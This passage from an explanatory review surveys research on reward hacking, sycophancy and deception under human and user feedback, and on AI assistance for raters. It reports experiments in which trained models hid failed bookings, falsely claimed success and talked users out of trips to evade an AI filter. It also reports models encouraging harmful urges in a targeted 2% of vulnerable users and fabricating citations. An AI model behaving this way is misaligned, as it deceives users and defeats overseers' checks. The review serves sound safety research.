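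Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with a reward model based on general human preferences, this time giving the full story to both the reward model and the model being trained. They replaced Llama 2, which could not process such long texts, with the newer Llama 3.1. They also changed the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering and the reward model's instructions distinguished verified quotations from unverified ones. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, and the reward hacking disappeared.

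In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but went back to the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed near chance, but there was no longer any reward hacking, which they defined as accuracy falling while the reward rose. Missing text was therefore not the whole explanation. They did not test the new model and the new prompts separately, so it is unclear which one stopped the reward hacking.

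Chandna and colleagues' definition is also narrower than the effect Wen and colleagues measured, in which people approved of more answers while accuracy stayed about the same. A model whose accuracy stayed near chance could still have learned to argue more persuasively. Chandna and colleagues reran only this setting and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the wrong answers were in either run.

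Even in the successful run, the remaining wrong answers might have become harder to catch. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% in that run, so even if the false positive rate had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original experiment, the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted would have fallen from about 24% to about 20%. A gain in accuracy can outweigh a large rise in persuasiveness, but a model can learn to be more accurate only if it has the information it needs.

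### The original authors' reply

In a reply published with the re-examination, Wen and colleagues defend the set-up as realistic. They say they withheld the story from the reward model to simulate raters who lack the time to check a long text for every answer. They add that popular training software often shortens texts, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones.

They also deny that they in effect built the deception in. They never instructed the models to deceive, trained them on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They made the rewards flawed on purpose, but they think these flaws differ enough from the weaknesses of real evaluators that fooling the evaluators still counts as unintended. They concede that intentionality is a spectrum and that people can reasonably disagree about where to draw the line.

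The reply is persuasive about intent. Any reward based on ratings has flaws that a model might exploit. If a flawed reward were enough to make deception intentional, no RLHF experiment could study unintended deception.

It is less persuasive about realism. The human evaluators could look up a quotation in the story, even in three minutes, but the reward model could not, so it was less able to check answers than the people it stood in for. Hiding most of the story from the model being trained does not simulate a hurried rater, and it removes the honest way to earn a reward.

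The paper also describes its training as a standard RLHF pipeline and does not discuss these limits. An appendix omits the story from the inputs it lists for both the reward model and the trained model, although the trained model was given part of it. Readers therefore could not tell from this list what each model received.

### Which claims survive

The re-examination did not challenge the human measurements. People accepted more wrong outputs after the model's training, even though nobody had designed the rewards to encourage deception and they could check the outputs in their own way. This is good evidence that a model that learns to exploit a flawed reward can also end up fooling real people.

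The programming result is the more reliable of the two, because most problem descriptions were complete and the reward resembled how evaluators checked programs. But that resemblance also makes the result less surprising, since training rewarded programs for passing two simple tests and the evaluators also relied on simple tests.

The study no longer supports the claim that standard RLHF has this effect, and its increases of 18 to 24 points in the false positive rate are not estimates of what happens in commercial training. It also provides little evidence about paid raters. Chatbot Arena votes come from users, and the programming reward came from tests. Only one reward model was trained on earlier verdicts from people recruited to judge answers, and that model did not see the story either.

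Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in ordinary training on raters' judgments. They say the problem has occurred in practice when models are trained on users' approval instead.

The shortened stories do not represent ordinary training well, but they may be a fair stand-in for very hard tasks. If a model cannot find the right answer and the rater cannot check the answer it gives, arguing more convincingly is again the easiest way to earn a higher rating. The original result therefore matters more if developers often train models on such tasks.

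### Newer evidence

No newer study appears to have trained a language model on raters' judgments and then tested whether people found its mistakes harder to catch. Wu worked with real raters, but tested whether they noticed swapped choices. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a simulated robot arm exploited a reward model trained on accurate human labels, but it did not fool the people.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied what raters prefer, distinguishing warranted from unwarranted agreement with the user. They had an AI grader score answers from three datasets of human choices. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more validating than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less validating in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators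 from five countries. Many of the clearest gaps appeared where the user was right.

The datasets differed more when users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters. For these claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly favoured the less validating answer. Chatbot Arena voters are users who choose between answers to their own prompts, while HH-RLHF used crowd-workers who imagined having written the request. Paid raters may therefore reward undeserved agreement less than users do, although the datasets also differ in topics and instructions.

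Training can amplify even a weak preference. In HH-RLHF pairs where one answer was more validating, raters chose it about 59% of the time. In the earlier worked example, with β = 0.1, a preference of that size would raise a habit from 1% of outputs to roughly a quarter. However, the 59% includes deserved agreement, and a reward model might learn to distinguish that from undeserved agreement.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested when sycophancy appears during training. They ran three sycophancy tests on three open models, using versions saved after each stage. After learning from example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy scores they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

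This is evidence against treating preferences as the main source of sycophancy, but it is less informative about misleading answers that raters fail to notice. The three tests measure whether a model sides with or affirms the user, not whether its mistakes are hard to spot. The preference training also used DPO or a similar method, which typically learns from a fixed set of comparisons. Unlike the models in Wen and colleagues' experiment, a model trained this way does not try out new answers and learn which ones win approval.

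Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, studied fabricated citations, which resemble the invented evidence in the reading task. Training after the initial stage raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7% on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the models with this later training, but not in the original models. A simple preference model, given only surface features of the citations and no information about whether the sources existed, scored the later models' answers higher 86% of the time because they contained more citations.

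No human raters took part, and Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". A model that has learned to follow instructions might also invent a source simply because someone asked for one. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether the fabrication rate also changes.

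## Training on the satisfaction of users

Chatbot users rate answers for free, whereas developers must pay contractors for ratings. Users also know things that contractors don't, such as whether the advice fitted their situation. Developers therefore increasingly train on user feedback, although it gives a model more ways to get higher ratings than its answers deserve.

Unlike most contractors, users have a stake in the answer and may badly want to hear that they were right. Some are lonely, addicted or in distress. Most people who press thumbs-up do so immediately, before they have acted on the advice or discovered that it was wrong.

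The model also has information about the person who will rate it, from the conversation and sometimes from a stored memory of earlier ones. It can therefore learn a different approach for each kind of user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that with paid raters, a model can usually exploit only weaknesses the raters share.

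### A training loop with simulated users

Williams and colleagues studied what training on user satisfaction teaches a model by placing Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, in four settings.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user describes a harmful urge, such as gambling or violence | To encourage it |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see | To hide the error |
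| Action advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | The user reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. Language models played the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10. Llama-3-8B-Instruct played the users in three settings, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played them for action advice, where Llama's ratings were not realistic enough.

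In each round of training, the current model held new conversations. The best-rated sixteenth counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. KTO, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs, then adjusted the model towards the first group and away from the second. The rounds continued until user satisfaction stopped rising.

The original model almost always behaved well, except in some action-advice conversations. But some of its answers were slightly more encouraging than others, and if users preferred those, the next round of training started from a more encouraging model. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. It also appeared in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

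In the booking setting, the tool always failed, and users tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded. At other times it questioned whether the user should make the trip, or kept asking for details as if it had never tried to book. The problem resembles the hidden CUDA error in Lang and colleagues' example, but here the model also writes the report that the user relies on.

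The action-advice setting rewarded the model for influencing what users did, because a simulated user who took the harmful action had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to make users much more likely to take that action. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for harmful actions to lead so reliably to higher ratings.

### How the model targeted 2% of users

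Many people in therapy would rate a hard truth above encouragement to keep drinking, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into a vulnerable group, who gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, and an independent group, who did not. Each conversation included background notes on the user's character, which suggested that vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

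Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the other users appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening at smaller percentages.

The majority's ratings do not protect the minority if the model can tell the two groups apart. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and harmful encouragement raises a vulnerable user's rating by g points and lowers an independent user's rating by l points. If the model had to treat everyone alike, encouragement would raise its average rating only if 0.02g > 0.98l, so g would have to be more than 49 times l. But a policy can give different answers to different inputs. If the notes reveal who is vulnerable, encouraging only those users raises the average rating whenever g is above zero, regardless of l.

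Partial information also helps. If a phrase is ten times as common among vulnerable users, then about 17% of the people who use it are vulnerable, and g needs to be only about five times l. Perfect targeting raises the average rating across all users by just 0.02g, so a developer who watches the average would barely see a change.

In follow-up experiments, half of the users were vulnerable and the notes no longer mentioned gullibility. The model learned to target people by their favourite colour when vulnerable users liked red and independent users liked blue. When both groups began with identical messages, the model could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with independent users. These experiments show that the model can use arbitrary or subtle cues, but not that it could find a 2%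 minority from subtle cues alone.

Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. When it gave a vulnerable user harmful advice, the reasoning almost always presented the advice as being for the user's own good, and often included a plan to mislead them. The model's training had not included written reasoning. The reasoning is weak evidence of intent, because the prompt pressed the model very hard for its motives, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer.

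### Safety data and AI judges

Williams and colleagues tested one remedy, continuing safety training while the model learns from users, by mixing in examples from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, another public dataset of safety comparisons. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy talk, even when such examples made up 75% of the training data. A model can learn from general examples of good behaviour and still learn that one particular kind of user rewards something else.

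The added data did improve the model's scores on standard tests, which could mislead a developer. Even without it, the trained models often scored about the same as the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ. The tests contained nothing to trigger the targeted behaviour.

The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. Williams and colleagues tried a general instruction, a list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was consistently the best.

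In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The judge often let these conversations through, even though it could see the tool's error and its instructions gave hiding errors as an example of deception. The new behaviour is probably harder for users to discover too, because someone who stays home because of the weather may never learn that the tool failed, whereas a traveller with no ticket eventually finds out.

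The filter removed one way of avoiding bad ratings, and training strengthened another that the filter missed. This didn't require any foresight by the model. Cotra predicted a similar result for training that penalizes only the deception people catch.

The judge was much better at recognising harm in therapy talk and political questions, where the harm was more obvious. The conversations it let through were much less harmful than average, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline cases. This is probably because the highest-rated conversations that pass a filter are often the ones most similar to those it blocks.

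### What simulated users can and cannot show

These experiments show how training affects a model when some users reward harmful encouragement, but not how many real users do so. Williams and colleagues wrote the prompts that made some simulated users behave this way. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users do the same, and the 2% experiment supports this argument when the model can recognise that minority.

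The simulation may also exaggerate how easily a model learns to exploit users. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was the starting model for training and also simulated most of the users, so the trained model may have learned to exploit quirks in Llama's ratings that people do not share. Every simulated conversation also received a score, whereas real users rarely rate anything.

Williams and colleagues did not train on real users because of the cost and the ethical problems. They cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues as evidence that real people can be misled in a similar way, but a re-examination by Chandna and colleagues has since weakened that evidence.

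Meta has trained on real users' reactions, as Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can mark a message with a heart, and they do so for about one in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They trained several chatbots, each with a different weight on the heart model, and compared them in live use on at least a million prompts each.

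| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on paid annotators' preferences, so the two kinds of feedback conflicted here. The 28% increase was about 280 extra hearts per million messages, and was largest in emotional uses such as role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

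With the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had not finished talking. In the training data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely to earn a heart, because people often leave one at the end of a pleasant conversation. This is reward hacking but hardly manipulation, because a needless goodbye doesn't deceive users. More seriously, the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so it offered little protection against pleasant falsehoods.

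Evidence also suggests that real users approve of some conversations that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments for them, or take over personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average.

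The analysis had no data on users after their conversations ended, so it mostly measured the potential for harm. It did find some people who had sent messages drafted by the AI to partners or relatives and immediately regretted it. A thumbs-up given when the draft appeared would not have reflected that regret.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

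OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

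OpenAI thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also found that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases. Neither account separates the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes, so the episode is evidence that user ratings contributed, but not that they were the only cause.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in live use, and they seemed to like it.

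The A/B test could not independently check the ratings because it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, users' choices between answers, and patterns of use. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in the test too.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", and some were concerned about its tone and style, though nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead despite these impressions because the numbers were favourable and the users in the test had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

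The release finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. This speed is reassuring only about obvious failures like this one, in which the flattery was widespread and easy to recognise. A model that misled one user in fifty might have produced no such reaction.

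Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an early trial for users who volunteer to give direct feedback. These changes address the release decision that went wrong in April, but Williams and colleagues' models that targeted certain users passed general sycophancy tests. Catching such targeting would also require checking a model's conversations with the users it was trained on.

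In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to offer more personalisation. Measuring satisfaction later gives users time to discover a false claim, though research on hindsight feedback has found that satisfaction can rise while the benefit to users falls. Personalisation could help users who want blunt answers, but it also gives a model more of the information it would need to target people.

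### Whether users want more agreement

Two large studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether users prefer sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in Science, found that people rated affirming answers more highly. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found no preference for more sycophancy than chatbots already show.

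Cheng and colleagues first compared 11 models with people. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that all of these posters had, but the models affirmed them in 51% of cases.

In three experiments, participants either imagined being in such a conflict or discussed one from their own lives. Those who received affirming replies were more convinced they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They still rated these replies as better and were more willing to return to the adviser. Many described the affirming models as objective or fair.

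Conlon and Schwardmann gave each participant ten of 30 decision tasks, such as investing money, forecasting earnings or sharing a sum with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one told to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2.

| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
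|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,405 | 1,510 |
| Subject | Conflicts with other people | 30 decision tasks, many of them economic |
| Comparison | Affirming or disapproving replies | No chatbot, an ordinary one, or a more sycophantic one |
| Effect on judgment | Affirmation made people surer they were right | The ordinary chatbot moved people away from their initial leaning |
| Effect on ratings | Affirming replies scored 9–15% higher for quality | The more sycophantic chatbot scored slightly lower |

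The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic too, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. But it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap between those who decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the gap would widen. Participants also made smaller errors on tasks with a correct answer, which suggests they had learned something useful.

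Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it, as a shopper discounts a salesperson's enthusiasm, so that only information remains. This would explain why extra sycophancy, which people had not allowed for, weakened the effect, and why the chatbot influenced infrequent AI users less.

The studies found that more affirmation leaves people closer to their starting positions. They differ mainly in what they compare. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval, so their results show that users prefer affirmation to disapproval. In the live conversations, the affirming model endorsed users about as often as commercial models do. Conlon and Schwardmann started from a similar level of sycophancy and increased it. Users may therefore like more agreement only up to roughly the level that current chatbots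 provide.

The topic may matter too. Being told that you treated a friend badly hurts more than being told to save more of two dollars. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other tasks, but none of their tasks involved a participant's own quarrel. They acknowledge that sycophancy may do more harm when people's identities are at stake.

Cheng and colleagues' results imply that training on user ratings would work against an attempt to make a model more critical. If users prefer affirmation when they are in the wrong, a model that tells them they are wrong loses reward. Conlon and Schwardmann's results count against a runaway process in which ratings make every model more and more flattering. They also tested 102 other models and found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024. That result reflects everything developers do, including the other reward signals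 they use to restrain sycophancy, so it doesn't show what user ratings would do alone.

The ratings in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were also a poor guide to what users gained. The more sycophantic chatbot had about 85% less effect on users' choices than the ordinary one, but its usefulness score was only 0.07 points lower on a five-point scale. Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 raised the same score by 0.18 points. Ratings would probably still have risen if training had combined the newer model's strengths with the extra sycophancy.

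The more sycophantic chatbot also had not been trained to please these users. It followed a single instruction to support every user's leaning, whether or not the user liked it. Training on ratings would instead reinforce the forms of agreement that users rate highly, especially with the people and on the subjects where agreement raises ratings most. A small average dislike of extra flattery would not prevent this, just as the 98% of users who were independent in Williams and colleagues' experiment did not protect the other 2%.

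## Giving raters AI assistance

The white lines OpenAI added to the robot hand's scene let evaluators see what they had been missing. When work is too long or technical for a rater to check unaided, developers can provide a second AI model as an assistant. Before the rater scores an answer, the assistant points out possible flaws, checks quotations against their source, runs tests or flags manipulative passages. The rater still gives the rating, and the rest of the training process stays the same.

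This can work because confirming a flaw is often easier than finding one. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asked ChatGPT for a Python function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's path started with that name. A rater who tried one file inside the folder and one in an unrelated folder would see the function open the first and refuse the second, and so would approve it.

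OpenAI's assistant, CriticGPT, commented on the faulty check, warning that users could get around it by giving another folder a similar name. A rater who reads this can put a file in "/safedir2" and see that the function opens it. The test takes a minute, and the reward model is then trained on a low rating instead of a high one.

In this case the assistant saves the rater time and effort, and may supply knowledge of file paths that the rater lacks. It can supply missing information only if it has access to something the rater doesn't. In Lang and colleagues' CUDA example, the assistant can find the suffix that hides errors if it reads the agent's commands, but not if it reads only the log the rater sees. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) likewise reports that what a checking model misses depends on what its developers show it, such as the source passages behind an answer.

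An assistant can also warn a rater about flattery or a slanted description. It helps least when an AI has changed what the rater wants.

### Planted flaws in summaries

In an early test at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked paid raters to list the flaws in summaries of long passages (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Some raters worked alone, and others saw up to eight criticisms written by a model. Some summaries were deliberately misleading. Their writers had planted a flaw that was hard to detect and recorded what it was.

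Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with help. On summaries that the model had written, help lowered the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. To check whether the model had lowered ratings by leading raters to bad objections, the writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether each criticism was valid. They accepted 71% of the criticisms from assisted raters and 73% from unassisted ones, so the help produced more criticisms of about the same quality.

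Finding 45% of flaws instead of 27% could matter a lot in training. Suppose raters who find the flaw always choose an honest answer over the misleading one. For the misleading answer to win most comparisons, the other raters would have to prefer it more than about 68% of the time at the 27% rate, and more than about 91% of the time at the 45% rate. However, these raters were looking for flaws in one summary, which probably made them more alert than people choosing between two answers. Even with help, they missed more than half of the planted flaws.

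An AI assistant can help raters only with the flaws it states, and a model may detect flaws that it doesn't state. Saunders and colleagues measured this gap by having a model write two answers and comparing two ways of choosing between them. The first used the model's own estimate of how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. In the second, the model criticised both answers, and the researchers chose the one whose criticism a person found less serious.

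For summaries, the model's estimates led to better choices than its criticisms did, by about the same margin in small and large models. The models therefore seemed to have relevant knowledge that they did not put into words. The result was the same for logic puzzles but reversed for addition and reading comprehension. Saunders and colleagues also caution that a model might give a high estimate because it recognises the style of a careless writer, without identifying any particular flaw.

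### CriticGPT and invented bugs

McAleese and colleagues built CriticGPT from a GPT-4 model to review code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT and described each one. They were asked to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated critiques of the altered programs, knowing which bug a good critique should mention, and OpenAI used these ratings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

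CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the programs without help. The contractors, who came from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. A critic that makes more claims catches more real bugs but also reports more false ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance, but they did not know which setting would give the most accurate ratings.

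Critiques contained fewer invented bugs when contractors edited CriticGPT's drafts than when CriticGPT worked alone. The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own. Their edited critiques were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, so the contractors contributed mainly by removing false claims.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had marked as flawless, most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, that person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. The comparison somewhat favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in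 which it had reported a problem, while the 6% comes from a separate sample that was not selected this way.

The study did not test whether a model trained on assisted ratings misleads people less. McAleese and colleagues considered that experiment too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They note that this assumption may be wrong because a critic could remove some human biases but add consistent errors of its own.

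### When raters copy the assistant

Amplified oversight is Google DeepMind researchers' term for using AI to help people supervise AI systems, even those that surpass human experts. The researchers hope for complementarity, in which people and AI make different mistakes and so do better together than either does alone.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Raters marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using human ratings for those sentences and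 the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave raters different parts of the fact-checker's work on these uncertain sentences. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdict did much better than unaided raters when the verdict was right, but worse when it was wrong. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations did better when the verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong. With this second group's ratings, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

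Some of that last gain may have come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they measured accuracy on. In a later round, individual raters' unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer helped. Showing these more practised raters the full output, including the verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate.

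Two studies from 2026 tried other kinds of help on a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. In another condition, the model divided each question into smaller tasks and left people the ones it was unsure about. This did not help with detecting deception, probably because the smaller tasks were about a conversation's topic rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

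Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including possibly deceptive answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. One AI assistant, based on Anthropic's Sonnet, offered up to three candidate answers in random order. The other, based on Gemini, divided the task into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about.

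The table gives the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with working unaided.

| Study | Help given | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Search results and quotations | +8.0 | +2.5 (not significant) |
| Xu and colleagues | Two likeliest answers | +17.4 | +5.3 (not significant) |
| Shi and colleagues | Up to three candidate answers | +7.3 | −16.1 |
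| Shi and colleagues | Task divided into parts | +11.5 | −14.4 |

In Shi and colleagues' study, raters' overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5% without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with the divided task. But the share of all items on which the rater was right and Sonnet was wrong fell from 12.7% without help to about 7% with candidate answers. Raters also recognised 81.2% of unsafe plans with candidate answers, compared with 89.7% without help. A rater who agrees with the AI more often can be less useful for catching its mistakes, even if their overall accuracy stays the same.

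Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so the help may not have caused the whole difference. They also defined "wrong" by the model's standalone answers, which sometimes differed from the advice raters saw. The other two studies may have avoided such losses because they gave help only on items where the AI was unsure. If so, the losses come mostly from the AI's confident mistakes, which are also the hardest for raters to question.

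The benefits of AI assistance can outweigh the harm from over-reliance. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used AI recommendations to check court documents against a list of legal requirements. They accepted some wrong recommendations but caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they generally did better than either unaided people or the AI alone. Reviewers could compare each recommendation with the document, which may explain why checking worked better there than on Shi and colleagues' more varied tasks.

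Most of these assistants proposed answers, whereas a critic only reports flaws. But raters can also rely too much on a critic, by assuming an answer is sound when the critic finds no flaws.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests several safeguards against over-reliance. Raters can record their own judgment before they see the AI's, which also lets developers count how often the assistant turns a correct rating into a wrong one. Developers can plant known errors to test whether raters still catch them. If the assistant is a critic, the most informative errors would be ones the critic misses. Developers can also move raters between assisted and unassisted work to keep them alert and maintain their skills.

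These proposals come from research on automation, and Mitchell and colleagues did not test them in a training process. They acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance and that any measure of attention can become a target. They worry that tired raters approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, and that training then produces more of it.

### Assistants with the same blind spots

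Suppose a rater working alone misses 60% of flaws and an assistant misses 30%. Both will miss 18% of flaws if their mistakes are unrelated, and 30% if the assistant misses only flaws that the rater also misses. This overlap matters more once training begins, because the policy gains most from flaws that neither notices. In Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, an AI filter blocked false claims of success, and the model learned to talk users out of their trips instead. Tests on a model's outputs before training can therefore overstate how much protection an assistant will give.

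Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model acting as judge marks wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake. Judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or model family. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

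An obvious precaution is to use an assistant from a different model family. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families. Mixing families made the models' errors less correlated but did not reduce the blind spot. Probes of the models' internal activity made errors at least as correlated as those in the models' answers, and harder to detect. The models judged fixed claims, and errors may overlap more when one model judges another's writing.

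People's mistakes overlap less with a model's than another model's mistakes do. In Shi and colleagues' data, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. Someone who always picked the right answer when either source had it would have scored 78% to 79% with a person and a model, but 74.9% with the two models. This is a reason to keep unassisted human ratings for some of the data, but it is difficult to know when to trust them. Shi and colleagues tried 260 ways of choosing between human and AI answers, mostly based on confidence, and on average these did slightly worse than using the better source for everything.

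An assistant with different evidence is probably a better safeguard than one from a different developer. An assistant that runs a program will notice a crash even if it would have written the same bug. One that searches the original text for a quotation does not have to rely on whether the quotation sounds plausible. This works only for flaws that a test or document can expose, so it offers little protection when two models share the same mistaken idea of good advice.

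### Assistants trained on human approval

CriticGPT learned from human ratings of its critiques. If raters cannot tell a real bug from a convincing false one, training rewards convincing false bugs, and the original problem reappears in the critic's own reward signal.

Planted bugs partly solve this problem because raters who know about a bug in advance can see whether a critique found it, however persuasive the critique is. McAleese and colleagues report that critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated evaluations. They suspect that without a known bug to refer to, raters agreed less often about which critiques were better, which made the reward model less accurate.

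Developers cannot use a planted bug to check whether the critic's other complaints are true. They could require evidence that a rater can check without trusting the critic, such as an input that makes the program fail. Planted bugs also differ from a model's natural errors, and may differ even more from errors that survive training because raters overlook them, so a critic that is good at finding planted bugs can still be poor at finding the errors raters overlook.

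If raters need help to judge the critiques too, developers can train further assistants for that job, an approach that recursive oversight takes up.

### DISARM and false alarms

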